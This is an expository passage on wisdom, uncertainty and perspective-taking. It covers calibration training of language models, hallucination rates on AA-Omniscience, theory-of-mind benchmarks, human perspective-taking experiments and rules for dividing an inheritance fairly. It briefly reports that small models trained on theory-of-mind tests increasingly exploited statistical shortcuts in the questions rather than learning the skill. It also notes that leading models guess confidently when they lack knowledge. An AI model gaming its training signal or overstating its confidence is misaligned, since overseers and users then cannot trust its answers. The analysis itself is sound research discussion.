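Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, using 20,000 training questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared the result with the same model trained on the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and the share of right answers in each band. An error of 0.10 means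 an average gap of 10 percentage points. The other tests in the table covered trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Right answers, trained type of question | Calibration error, trained type of question | Right answers, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
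| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward improved the model's answers but did not make its stated confidence reliable. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model with 63% right answers would get by always stating complete certainty. Given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the one with the higher stated confidence would have picked the right answer no more often than a coin toss. With the Brier term, this method would have picked the right answer 69% of the time.

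That is a gain in self-knowledge, but a smaller one than the fall in calibration error suggests. A model that got 62.1% of its answers right and stated 62% confidence in all of them would have an average Brier loss of about 0.24. The model trained with the ordinary reward had a loss of 0.37, and the one trained with the Brier term had a loss of 0.21. Stating the same well-chosen confidence for every answer would therefore achieve most of the improvement. The model mainly learned how often it was right on this type of question, and learned less about which answers were right.

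This may help explain why the training carried over only partly to other subjects. On the six other tests, the model with the Brier term was much better calibrated than either of the others, but its calibration error was still seven times as large as on the questions it had trained on. When Damani and colleagues asked it the same question several times, it also sometimes gave different answers with confidences that added up to well over 100%, although only one could be right.

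A second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, had a similar result. The Brier term reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, but the error on other subjects was still 0.25. Damani and colleagues also tried briefly training the model beforehand to imitate another model's written analyses of uncertainty, which lowered the error on other subjects to 0.18. However, the model then answered only 43.8% of those questions correctly, compared with 47.8% before any training, possibly because it had lost some of its earlier knowledge.

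Asking a model to reflect requires no further training. Johnson and colleagues mention that the prompt "could you be wrong?" leads models to consider possible errors and biases. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, however, asking the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without such an analysis and 0.03 with it. Outcome feedback therefore accounted for most of the improvement. Rewarding a model for sounding humble would be a poor substitute, since a speaker who errs one time in ten and one who errs nine times in ten can both say "I may be wrong".

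### Why leading models guess at such different rates

Leading AI systems differ enormously in how they behave when they do not know something, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This suggests that learning from the world does not make all learners equally humble. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test, which originally had 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, including partial answers and refusals. It measures roughly how often a model guesses when it does not know.

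Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The firm's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October was 50%. The results page for the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon.

Systems with identical self-knowledge could differ as much as these figures do, so the figures do not necessarily rank self-knowledge. For example, suppose three perfectly calibrated systems have the same factual knowledge. Given 100 questions, each system has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40, a 60% chance on each of another 30 and a 20% chance on each of the remaining 30. The systems differ only in their confidence threshold for answering.

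| Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 38 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 14 | 30 | 32% |
| 0.9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% |

Changing the threshold alone moves the rate from 3% to 100%, a wider range than the real systems span. The most cautious system has a low rate, but it also gives the fewest right answers.

Something similar may explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. A system with the same knowledge as Carbon could have nearly matched Opus's results by answering another 20 of every 100 questions,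 with about a one-in-three chance of getting each right.

Which of the two did better depends on the penalty for mistakes. Carbon is ahead if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and Opus is ahead if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point. Artificial Analysis has to choose a weighting in its general ranking of models too. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

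This does not prove that Opus knows its limits as well as Carbon does, because poor self-knowledge could produce the same totals. A low rate can also mislead. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A system that refuses every question has a rate of zero without knowing anything about itself. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, such a system would have come fourth among the 36 models they tested, because most of the others had negative net scores.

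Companies can change the rate quickly from one version to the next. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a drop of 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If the only change had been a higher threshold for answering, GPT-6 Astra would have made fewer lucky guesses and its accuracy would have fallen. The model must therefore also have improved either at recalling facts or at distinguishing those it could recall from those it couldn't.

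Jackson and colleagues found that larger models usually gave more right answers but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and that a model's general ability did not reliably predict its hallucination rate. This fits the argument about convergence fairly well. As models grow, they learn more of the same facts, but how readily they guess depends partly on how confident they must be before answering, and the facts do not determine that threshold. The test's instructions do not specify it either, so each model applies the threshold it acquired in training.

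A better test would state the threshold, change it, and see whether the model adjusts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined to answer more often when the stated threshold was higher. Stating the penalty for errors also improved their scores. With a penalty of 1 point per error, GPT-5 averaged 0.05 points per question when the penalty was not stated and 0.18 when it was. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22, and the other two improved by less. Stating the penalty does not teach a model any facts about the world, so some of the earlier errors must have come from a low threshold for answering.

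The models could also recognise some limits that their ordinary answers did not reflect. In a variant of the experiment, each model answered twice and then abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent, which raised GPT-5's average from 0.18 to 0.30. Similarly, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it, yet could identify 87% of its own mistakes.

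With larger penalties of 3 and 9 points for errors, however, all four models averaged below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the stated rule would not average below zero, because it could always decline to answer. These models, all released in 2025, therefore either overestimated their knowledge or failed to act on accurate estimates of it. Both self-knowledge and the choice of threshold affect how often a model guesses, and the rates of 4% to 59% in late 2026 do not show how much each contributes.

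### Questions that nobody can score

Scoring a response requires a correct answer to compare it with. AA-Omniscience therefore filters out ambiguous questions and keeps those with a single short, exact answer. This is sensible for a test of factual knowledge, but it excludes most of the problems for which people want wisdom.

Some factual questions are never resolved. A woman who ends her marriage does not find out how the next ten years would have gone if she had stayed. She can practise on questions that do get answers and hope the skill carries over, but it may not. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, calibration worsened considerably from one subject to another, even though all the subjects had known answers. Questions that get resolved are also unusually short-term and clearly worded, so success on them may give her too much confidence about the marriage.

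Even when nobody can list all the possible outcomes, people can reserve some probability for "something else". A cardiologist might list three possible causes of a patient's symptoms and give a 10% chance to causes not on the list. Over many patients, she can check how often the true cause was missing from her list. This works for surprises that recur in roughly the same form. It would not help her much with a new kind of implant, because she has no similar implants to count.

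Uncertainty about values cannot be scored the way a forecast of rain can. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that it is wrong to deceive a dying patient about his prognosis. To calculate her Brier score, someone has to enter a 1 if she is right or a 0 if she is wrong, but no event shows which to enter. The patient may die more peacefully, or he may discover the deception and stop trusting his family. These facts are relevant, yet two people could know all of them and still disagree about whether deceiving him was wrong. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have true answers, and even if such answers exist, they cannot be observed as rain can.

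A trainer could use the verdicts of raters instead. The same mathematics would then reward learners for predicting those verdicts. If 80% of the raters at one hospital condemn the deception, a learner who trains on their verdicts minimises expected loss by reporting 0.8. If only 30% condemn it at another hospital, the best report there is 0.3. Both learners would be perfectly calibrated about their raters without having learned whether the deception was wrong.

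The doctor can still correct her moral judgements in two ways. First, she can check that her confidence levels are consistent. If she is 70% confident that the deception is wrong and 60% confident that it is permissible, she has made a mistake whatever the truth is, like the model whose confidences in rival answers added up to more than 100%. But a colleague who is 30% confident that it is wrong and 70% confident that it is permissible is as consistent as someone with the opposite view. Second, she can check the factual beliefs behind a judgement. If her opinion rests partly on a belief that patients cope well with bad news, she can test that belief and improve her calibration about it. She may then change her mind, or find that her uncertainty was about values.

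She also has to decide how confident she must be that the deception is wrong before she refuses to take part. With a factual question, she could first decide how bad an error would be and then estimate her chance of making one. Here, to decide how bad an error would be, she would have to compare the wrong of deceiving the patient with the wrong of causing him needless distress, and she is unsure how the two compare.

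## Taking other people's perspectives

The doctor may be unsure about deceiving a dying patient partly because she doesn't know how much he wants to hear about his prognosis. She can ask him that, but no observation will tell her whether deception is wrong. Perspective-taking should help her see that she needs to ask. However, researchers use the term for three different activities, and only one of them is corrected as a weather forecast is, by comparison with what turns out to be true.

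### Three activities with one name

Wisdom researchers often test people with letters to an advice column. In one letter, the writer's husband, Ralph, has a sister, Dawn, and a brother, Curt. Their parents died six years ago. Dawn has now designed and ordered a costly headstone on her own and expects both brothers to pay a share. The writer asks what to do.

She could look at her own problem from outside, for example by asking what she would advise a stranger to do, which psychologists call self-distancing. She could acknowledge that others see the matter differently, by noting that Dawn may regard the headstone as a family duty while the brothers regard it as Dawn's own purchase. Or she could infer what Dawn actually thinks, such as whether Dawn believed her brothers had agreed to pay. This uses theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend.

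People can do one of these things without the others. The writer may calmly advise herself as she would a stranger without ever wondering about Dawn's reasons. Or she may recognize that Dawn has a point of view but be completely wrong about what it is.

Tests of acknowledgement and tests of inference give credit for different things. *Theory of mind and wisdom* (Rakoczy, Wandt and colleagues, 2017) used both with 40 younger and 40 older German adults. In the wisdom test, participants read letters like the one above and said how the conflict would develop and what people should do. They were told there were no right or wrong answers, and raters gave up to two points for acknowledging other people's perspectives. In the theory-of-mind test, participants explained why a character in a story did something. In one story, a traffic policeman stops a bank robber to check his driving licence, and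 the robber gives himself up. To get full marks, participants had to recognise that the robber wrongly thought the policeman knew about the robbery.

The older adults did worse than the younger ones at inference but not at acknowledgement, which suggests that these are separate abilities. But when Rakoczy and colleagues used similar stories for both tests, the contrast shrank or disappeared, so it probably came partly from differences between the stories.

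### The dispute over theory of mind

The common wisdom model limits perspectival metacognition to thinking about one's own thinking, which excludes theory of mind. Lees and Young think this is a mistake, and they use the model's own example of stealing a train ticket to deliver a friend's wedding rings to show why. They ask what made the wiser traveller think of loyalty. He may have imagined the friend's reaction, or what a third person would do in his place. He may have remembered people resenting an earlier disloyalty, or being hurt by one himself and realising that others feel the same. All of these involve theory of mind. The only alternative they can find is that a book or a teacher taught him when loyalty matters, but then he is applying a rule, much like the unwise traveller who applies "stealing is wrong".

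This argument shows that the traveller needs some theory of mind, but not that he has to be good at it. He might wrongly expect the friend to be furious, when the friend would happily borrow a ring from a guest, and he would still have considered loyalty. Lees and Young themselves point out that people differ more in how accurately they think about other minds than in whether they do so. They expect wise people to be more accurate, but in 2020 they knew of no research that had tested this directly. Until someone tests it, a high score for considering other perspectives is weak evidence of understanding other people. Grossmann (2024), in the encyclopedia entry *Wisdom*, still lists as unresolved the related question of whether empathy is part of wisdom or distinct from it.

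Johnson and colleagues take a position in between. They hold that cooperation requires theory of mind, because what a partner will do depends on the partner's beliefs and goals. But they class the methods for inferring these beliefs and goals as object-level strategies. These include imagining oneself in the partner's position and reasoning from a general theory, such as the assumption that the partner is rational. Metacognition manages these methods, for example by finding out what the partner is capable of. Johnson and colleagues warn that an AI system might otherwise overestimate the abilities of the people it works with.

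On this account, inferring what another person thinks is like diagnosing a patient, and the wise part is knowing when the inference is unreliable. This division seems sensible, and it makes the metacognitive part measurable because researchers can compare how well people think they understand someone with how well they actually do.

### What could show that a perspective is wrong

If the writer predicts that Dawn will settle for half the money, she can offer half and see whether Dawn accepts. If she thinks Dawn is angry with Curt, she can ask Dawn. Neither check is perfect, because Dawn may lie or may not understand her own motives. But the result does not depend on the writer's values, since someone who sides with Dawn would get the same reply to the same offer as someone who finds her outrageous.

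If the writer says only that Dawn may see things differently, nothing Dawn says or does can prove the writer wrong. Saying how Dawn's view differs makes the claim testable, but that goes beyond acknowledgement to inference. Raters therefore have to score acknowledgement, and their agreement would not show that more acknowledgement is better. If everyone in a family wants the same headstone, someone who keeps raising imaginary disagreements could score well while misunderstanding everyone.

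Self-distancing, the habit of stepping back, is a procedure, so it is neither true nor false. Researchers can test whether it improves, for example, people's forecasts of how long a quarrel will last. The outcome is then direct evidence of whether a forecast needs correcting, but only indirect evidence of whether the habit does.

### Imagining and asking

Most people expect that imagining another person's point of view will help them understand that person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people. About 68% predicted that participants told to take the other person's perspective would do better than participants who weren't, and 16% predicted no difference.

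The researchers then ran 25 experiments. Participants read emotions from faces and postures, tried to spot fake smiles and lies, and predicted the preferences of strangers and romantic partners. Telling participants to take the other person's perspective did not consistently make them more accurate, and overall it made them slightly less accurate. It made them rely less on their own views, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

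Earlier studies had seemed more encouraging partly because they used situations where people were known to disagree, such as buying and selling. In those situations, anyone who stops assuming agreement becomes more accurate without learning anything about the other person. Among people who mostly agree, the same change makes predictions less accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that their spouses shared their own.

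The last of the 25 experiments compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered in words, so the predictors still had to translate those answers into ratings.

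| What predictors did | Average number exactly right, out of 20 | Average number they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.43 and 6.35 | 14.45 and 13.53 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Guessing at random would give about 2.9 right answers. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but the average distance between the prediction and the partner's rating was reliably larger with imagining. Predictors who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. This is not surprising, because the statements were chosen to be unrelated, but it means the predictors had learned facts about one person rather than a better way of reading people.

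Their overconfidence is more worrying. Across all the groups, predictors thought they had about 14 right when they had about 6, and those who expected higher scores did not do detectably better. *Through a looking glass darkly*, a review of research on how people judge other minds, concludes that asking is the most widely effective method, and that people seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective one. Unlike a weather forecaster, who finds out whether it rained just by waiting, a husband who misjudges his wife's opinions may never find out unless he asks. Johnson and colleagues illustrate perspective seeking with a cardiologist who consults her colleague, and the evidence favours doing that over trying to imagine what the colleague would say.

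These experiments tested an instruction rather than training. In the couples experiment, predictors did not find out after each statement whether they had been right, so they might still have improved with feedback on hundreds of predictions. Researchers have tried this kind of training on language models.

### How well language models track beliefs

In a typical theory-of-mind test, a character in a story moves an object while another character is away, and the test-taker must say where the absent character will look for it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that leading models match people on many such tests. However, small changes to the format can lower their scores, and a model that correctly states what someone believes does not always act accordingly.

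High scores can also come from shortcuts. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan watched the cake's last move together, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" is simply where the cake is now, even though the question seems to require four steps of reasoning. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many separate events such questions depend on, and found that only 2.5% of the four-step questions in Hi-ToM, a widely used test, depended on four. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that a single rule, naming the place where the object was when one particular character left, gets 95% on Hi-ToM.

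You et al. wrote new questions in which every step depends on a different event. Four leading models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% on one-step questions and 20.0% on four-step questions. The best of them, GPT-6 Sol, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. People scored only about 9% on four- and five-step questions, though they could not reread the stories. Much of the difficulty seems to be keeping track of the steps. On the questions written as narratives, models that reasoned step by step averaged 55.2%. The average rose to 76.6% when the models only had to record who saw what in each story and an ordinary program worked out the answers.

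It is less clear whether training produces a general skill. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained small models by reinforcement learning. The models improved on the kinds of test they had trained on but not on other kinds, and with longer training they increasingly exploited statistical patterns in the questions. Zhong and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They examined eight sets of questions and found shortcuts in four, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. They then compared training on sets with and without shortcuts, using small models that wrote out their reasoning and were rewarded for right answers.

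| Training material | Score on the same material, before and after | Score on new material, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM, a set with shortcuts | 62.0% → 94.3% | Hi-ToM: 43.6% → 35.3% |
| OpenToM, a clean set of stories | 46.4% → 89.1% | ToMATO, a clean set of conversations: 67.5% → 70.4% |
| OpenToM questions about what one person thinks | 50.7% → 95.0% | Questions about what one person thinks another thinks: 45.7% → 74.3% |
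| Scenes set in apartments | 45.0% → 83.3% | Five other settings, such as a medieval castle: 47.8% → 80.9% |

Training on the flawed set made the model worse elsewhere. With clean data, the skill carried over almost completely to stories with new settings, fairly well to more complicated questions of the same type, and much less to conversations. Training on stories gave only about an eighth of the gain from training directly on conversations, which brought a model to 90.0%.

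The feedback in these experiments is consistent, but it comes from whoever wrote the stories and the answer key. If a writer is mistaken about how jealous people behave, a model trained on their stories will learn the mistake. Answers from real people can correct such mistakes.

### Predicting real people

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on data that included about a million answers and choices, many of them from questionnaires. Chiron uses some of a person's answers to predict others. For example, it might use someone's attitudes to family and work to predict how justifiable that person considers cheating on taxes. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% across 29 areas, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. It could also make predictions for new people and for questionnaires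 left out of this part of its training.

General-purpose models get a lot of feedback from raters, and Ye and colleagues partly blame the models' weaker predictions on training that rewards responses raters find helpful or socially desirable. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) supports this explanation. It uses records of psychological experiments to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and finds that this training consistently makes their behaviour less human-like. Giving models information about a particular participant also failed to improve their predictions about that person, much as imagining a partner's day failed to help the couples.

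Chiron is still wrong about half the time, and predicting answers to a questionnaire is easier than predicting how Dawn will react to an offer she has never had before. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) distinguishes predicting new people in a familiar situation from predicting what people do when the rules or incentives change. Earlier evaluations often used well-known games such as the prisoner's dilemma, so they provide less evidence about how well models predict behavior under changed rules. Chiron has had some success with unfamiliar situations, correctly predicting the direction of the effect in 90.5% of comparisons from 15 social science experiments excluded from its training. But these were differences between groups, which are easier to predict than one person's reaction.

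### Which of the three could converge

Feedback could lead people who disagree to similar inferences about someone else. Two relatives with opposite opinions about the headstone could both learn to predict Dawn by making offers and asking questions, because her replies would correct the same errors in both of them. What they learned about Dawn might not help them with Curt, and the results from language models suggest that even a general method carries over unevenly between social settings. But the relatives could also learn how far to trust their understanding of someone, and when to ask, by comparing how many predictions they expected to get right with how many they got right.

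Feedback can correct the assumption that everyone shares one's opinion, which is one mistake connected with acknowledgement. This assumption is a factual belief, and asking people what they think can refute it. Feedback cannot settle whose perspective deserves attention. One teacher might tell pupils to consider what Dawn's dead parents would have wanted, while another might tell them to consider only the living. Each could train pupils to follow their advice consistently, and nothing Dawn or her brothers did would show that either teacher was wrong.

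Learners might converge on self-distancing if it reliably helped them get something they all wanted, as the investors in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment converged on whichever strategy paid. But if one person steps back from a quarrel to save the relationship and another to win the argument, they may learn to use self-distancing on different occasions, even from the same results.

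## Balancing conflicting interests

Relatives who could predict each other perfectly would still have to decide whose wishes should give way in a conflict. Wisdom researchers treat balancing such interests as a skill, and experience can correct part of it. But it also requires deciding how much one person's loss counts against another's gain, so a value judgement is harder to avoid here than in any other part of perspectival metacognition.

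### From the common good to compromise

According to Sternberg's *Balance Theory of Wisdom*, a wise person pursues a common good by balancing their own interests, such as pleasure or power, with those of other people and of a wider community or country, over both the short and long term.

Interests can be given unequal weight when they are balanced, depending on how much each option contributes to the common good. Sternberg acknowledges that people do not agree on what the common good is. A large part of wisdom is finding a good that is truly common and persuading others of it. The theory is therefore not intended to be neutral. The 1998 version referred simply to values, but later versions, such as the one in *The Intelligent Attitude*, specify "positive ethical values". Sternberg has since proposed a "tree-of-philosophy" theory of wisdom, in which ethics is a separate branch.

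Grossmann's research group needed something easier to ask about than the common good, so in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people recall a recent conflict and rate how much they used various ways of thinking. Five of its 21 statements, such as "Tried my best to find a way to accommodate both of us", are about compromise or resolving the conflict.

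Johnson and colleagues also favour compromise in their example of viewpoint balancing, where the mother tells her quarrelling children to compromise for now and put their relationship first in the long term. They define the skill without mentioning a common good, so their definition looks more neutral than Sternberg's. But integrating conflicting interests requires weighting them, and the definition gives no source for the weights.

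### Noticing, estimating and weighing

Suppose Nora and Paul inherit their mother's house. Nora wants to live in it and Paul wants money. A mediator has to notice whose interests the decision affects, estimate how each option would affect those people, and weigh the effects against each other.

She might forget about a lodger in the attic, who would have to leave if the siblings sold the house. The lodger can correct her by speaking up. But a sale would also slightly affect the neighbours, the local estate agents and everyone looking for a house in the area. She needs a view about whose interests count before anyone can say that she has overlooked an interest that matters.

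She can also correct her estimates. If she expects Paul to be content with a small payment, she can ask him now and ask again in a year. She may discover that the siblings' wishes conflict less than they thought, perhaps because Paul would be happy to wait for his money if he could have their mother's piano. *Successful negotiation of goal conflict* draws a similar distinction in a study of couples.

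Most participants in that study said it was useful to compromise, with each partner giving something up. Others talked about integrating both partners' goals so that both would be happy. Finding a solution that makes both happy depends mostly on knowing what people want.

When no such solution exists, the mediator has to weigh one sibling's interests against the other's.

### Three settlements

The table shows how satisfied each sibling would be with each of three possible settlements. If they fail to agree, the house stands empty while they pay lawyers, and both get 0.

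| Settlement | Nora | Paul | Sum | Product | Score of the worse-off sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payment: Nora keeps the house and pays Paul a little | 10 | 2 | **12** | 20 | 2 |
| High payment: Nora keeps the house and pays Paul more | 7 | 4 | 11 | **28** | 4 |
| Sale: they sell the house and split the money | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | **5** |

A mediator who wants the most total satisfaction will recommend the low payment. One who cares most about whoever does worse will recommend the sale. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal, which here is the high payment. All three procedures balance both siblings' interests and use the same estimates, so mediators can disagree about which procedure to use while agreeing on every fact about Nora and Paul.

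Adding the scores also makes sense only if a point represents the same amount of satisfaction for both siblings. Suppose Paul is sparing with high scores, and each of his points represents three times as much satisfaction as one of Nora's. On Nora's scale, his scores become 6, 12 and 15. The sale now has the highest sum, and the rule about the worse-off sibling selects the high payment. Asking each sibling for a score out of 10 would not show whether to make this adjustment, because people may use such scales differently.

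Nash's rule avoids this problem, since tripling all of Paul's scores triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. However, its result depends on what each sibling would have without a deal. If Nora already lives in the house and can stay there during the dispute, having no deal might be worth 5 points to her. She then gains 5 points from the low payment, 2 from the high payment and nothing from the sale. The products are 10, 8 and 0, so Nash's rule now selects the low payment. The result changes only because Nora has less to lose if the talks fail, and people disagree about whether that should earn her a better settlement.

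The result can also depend on whose interests count. Suppose the lodger would score 6 if Nora kept the house and 1 if the siblings sold it. A mediator who includes the lodger and wants the best outcome for whoever does worst will recommend the high payment instead of the sale.

All three procedures would reject a settlement worth 4 to Nora and 3 to Paul, because both siblings would prefer the high payment. Mediators with different values could therefore all learn to reject a settlement when another is better for both sides. This skill is valuable, but it doesn't help them choose among the three settlements in the table.

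### Whether later events can correct the weighing

A defender of viewpoint balancing might reply that the mediator will eventually get feedback. If she balances the siblings' viewpoints badly, they may reject her proposal, break their agreement or come to regret it. These outcomes do not depend on a rater's opinion of her reasoning.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to observe, but every settlement in the table is better for both siblings than no deal. If Paul has urgent debts, he may accept the low payment because he cannot wait for a better offer. His acceptance would show that he prefers 2 points to none, which the mediator already knew.

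Asking Paul again after he has paid his debts would be more informative. Even then, he may be satisfied because he never expected much. One 18-year-old man in the study of couples said he was usually okay with any change his partner wanted. He may have had no strong preferences, or he may have become used to giving way, and his acceptance would look the same in either case. Sternberg counts persuasion as part of wisdom, but a persuasive mediator can also win acceptance for a bad settlement. If acceptance were her only feedback, she might learn to ask for concessions from whoever complains least.

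People with less power may also have more practice in giving way. *Wisdom and Social Class* (Grossmann and Brienza, 2023) reports two studies in which people of higher social class reasoned less wisely about interpersonal situations, even after controlling for IQ. This may be because people with less money depend more on others' goodwill and so have to accommodate them. The result concerns wise reasoning as a whole rather than compromise alone, so it is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, some of what looks like skill in balancing interests is a response to having less power.

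An agreement's stability is better evidence in one respect, because a settlement that collapses within a month is of little use to anyone. One-sided agreements sometimes collapse. In the study of couples, some participants found it effective for one partner to concede, but a few said that expecting their partner to concede had led to further conflict.

This correction works only if the weaker party can cause trouble. The low payment may not last if Paul can go back to court or Nora will need his cooperation again, but it may last for the rest of their lives if he can't afford a lawyer and the siblings never meet again. The sale, by contrast, might collapse because Nora has the money to contest it. A mediator who learned only from which agreements lasted would learn to satisfy whichever sibling could cause more trouble.

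Regret seems closer to what the mediator cares about. A simple way to measure it is to compare what each sibling gets with the most they could have got from any of the three settlements (10 for Nora and 5 for Paul).

| Settlement | Nora's regret | Paul's regret | Total | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low payment | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| High payment | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Sale | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

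The low payment produces the least total regret, but this isn't independent support for it. Total regret is always 15 minus the sum of the siblings' scores, so it ranks the payments in the same order as the sum does. If the mediator instead minimizes the larger of the two regrets, the low and high payments tie. She still has to decide how to combine two people's regrets, which is the problem she started with.

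The regret people actually feel also depends on what they thought they deserved. If Nora believed she was entitled to the whole house, she may bitterly regret a settlement that most people would call generous to her. Good feelings can mislead in the same way. PsyPost's *Psychologists find a mindset that can foster positive feelings amid interpersonal conflict* (2020) describes two longitudinal studies in which Johanna Peetz and Igor Grossmann examined whether wise reasoning about a conflict improves the relationship afterwards. That outcome is worthwhile and measurable, but Paul might feel warmly towards Nora after either the low payment or the high one.

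The mediator could combine these tests by asking whether both siblings still endorse the agreement a year later, when they know all the relevant facts and neither depends on the other. This would expose some bad settlements, such as one that Paul signed because Nora had hidden a valuation of the house. But several settlements might still pass, and the mediator would also have to decide which pressures make an agreement suspect. Paul's debts and Nora's ability to stay in the house both weaken his position, and people may disagree about whether either gives Nora an unfair advantage.

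Johnson and colleagues hope that people and AI systems will keep revising their values towards a shared "reflective equilibrium", in which general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. A mediator who always favours the highest sum would have to prefer a settlement worth 13 to Nora and 0 to Paul over everything in the table. If she finds that unacceptable, she has a reason to change her rule. A colleague who always favours the worse-off sibling would have to prefer the sale to a settlement worth 100 to Nora and 4 to Paul, and may find that hard to accept. Both can become more consistent by revising their principles to fit their own judgements, but if those judgements differ, they may end up with different principles.

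### When compromise is unwise

So far, both siblings have had a reasonable claim to the house. Suppose instead that Paul sold his half to Nora two years ago, and she has the signed contract and proof of payment. He now demands another £100,000. If the mediator splits the difference, he gets £50,000 that he isn't owed. If he had demanded £200,000, he would have got £100,000. Someone who always meets others halfway gives them a reason to invent or exaggerate claims.

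Johnson and colleagues allow for this, since the mother in their example also checks for exploitation. The questionnaire only partly allows for it. Nora could truthfully report that she first considered whether a compromise was possible, thought it very important to resolve the situation, and tried to anticipate how that might happen. If she gave those three statements the top rating of 5, and gave 1 to the two about accommodating and satisfying both sides, she would average 3.4 for this part of the questionnaire. Someone who tried hard to satisfy Paul's baseless demand could average 5.

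Brienza and colleagues also measured how evenly people divided the blame for a conflict. Participants rated their own responsibility and the other person's from 1 to 5. The balance score was the average of the two ratings minus the difference between them. Someone who gave both people a 3 would score 3, while someone who gave the other person 5 and herself 1 would score 3 − 4 = −1. The researchers did not check who was actually at fault, so a person whose colleague had stolen from her would get a low score for describing the situation accurately.

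Both measures have a reasonable defence. The participants were recalling disagreements with friends and workmates, in which both people often have a point. On average, they rated the other person's responsibility at 3.8 and their own at 2.4. Unless most of them were the injured party, many probably underestimated their own part, and a more even division would have been more accurate. People with higher compromise scores were also somewhat more likely to say they had tried to solve the problem together with the other person, and less likely to say they had retaliated.

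Having a habit that usually works is different from being able to recognise when it will fail. *Self-Esteem Moderates the Effect of Compromising Thinking on Forgiveness*, a study of Chinese adolescents, measures a general preference for the middle ground with statements such as "It is more desirable to take the middle ground than go to extremes".

 

This study measures an attitude, so someone could score highly for seeking compromise without having examined either side's claim. A scale that always credits compromise therefore measures willingness to accommodate others, which may come from good judgement, a preference for the middle ground or fear of conflict.

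People also favour compromise more in others' conflicts than in their own. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, asked 399 people to recall a troubled relationship, either their own or a friend's, and rate the usefulness of various strategies on a five-point scale. Searching for a compromise averaged 3.85 for friends' conflicts and 3.67 for people's own. Wisdom researchers usually interpret such differences as a failure to reason wisely about oneself, and they may be right, since people often exaggerate their own claims. But those involved may know more about the dispute, and it is easier to recommend a concession that someone else will have to make.

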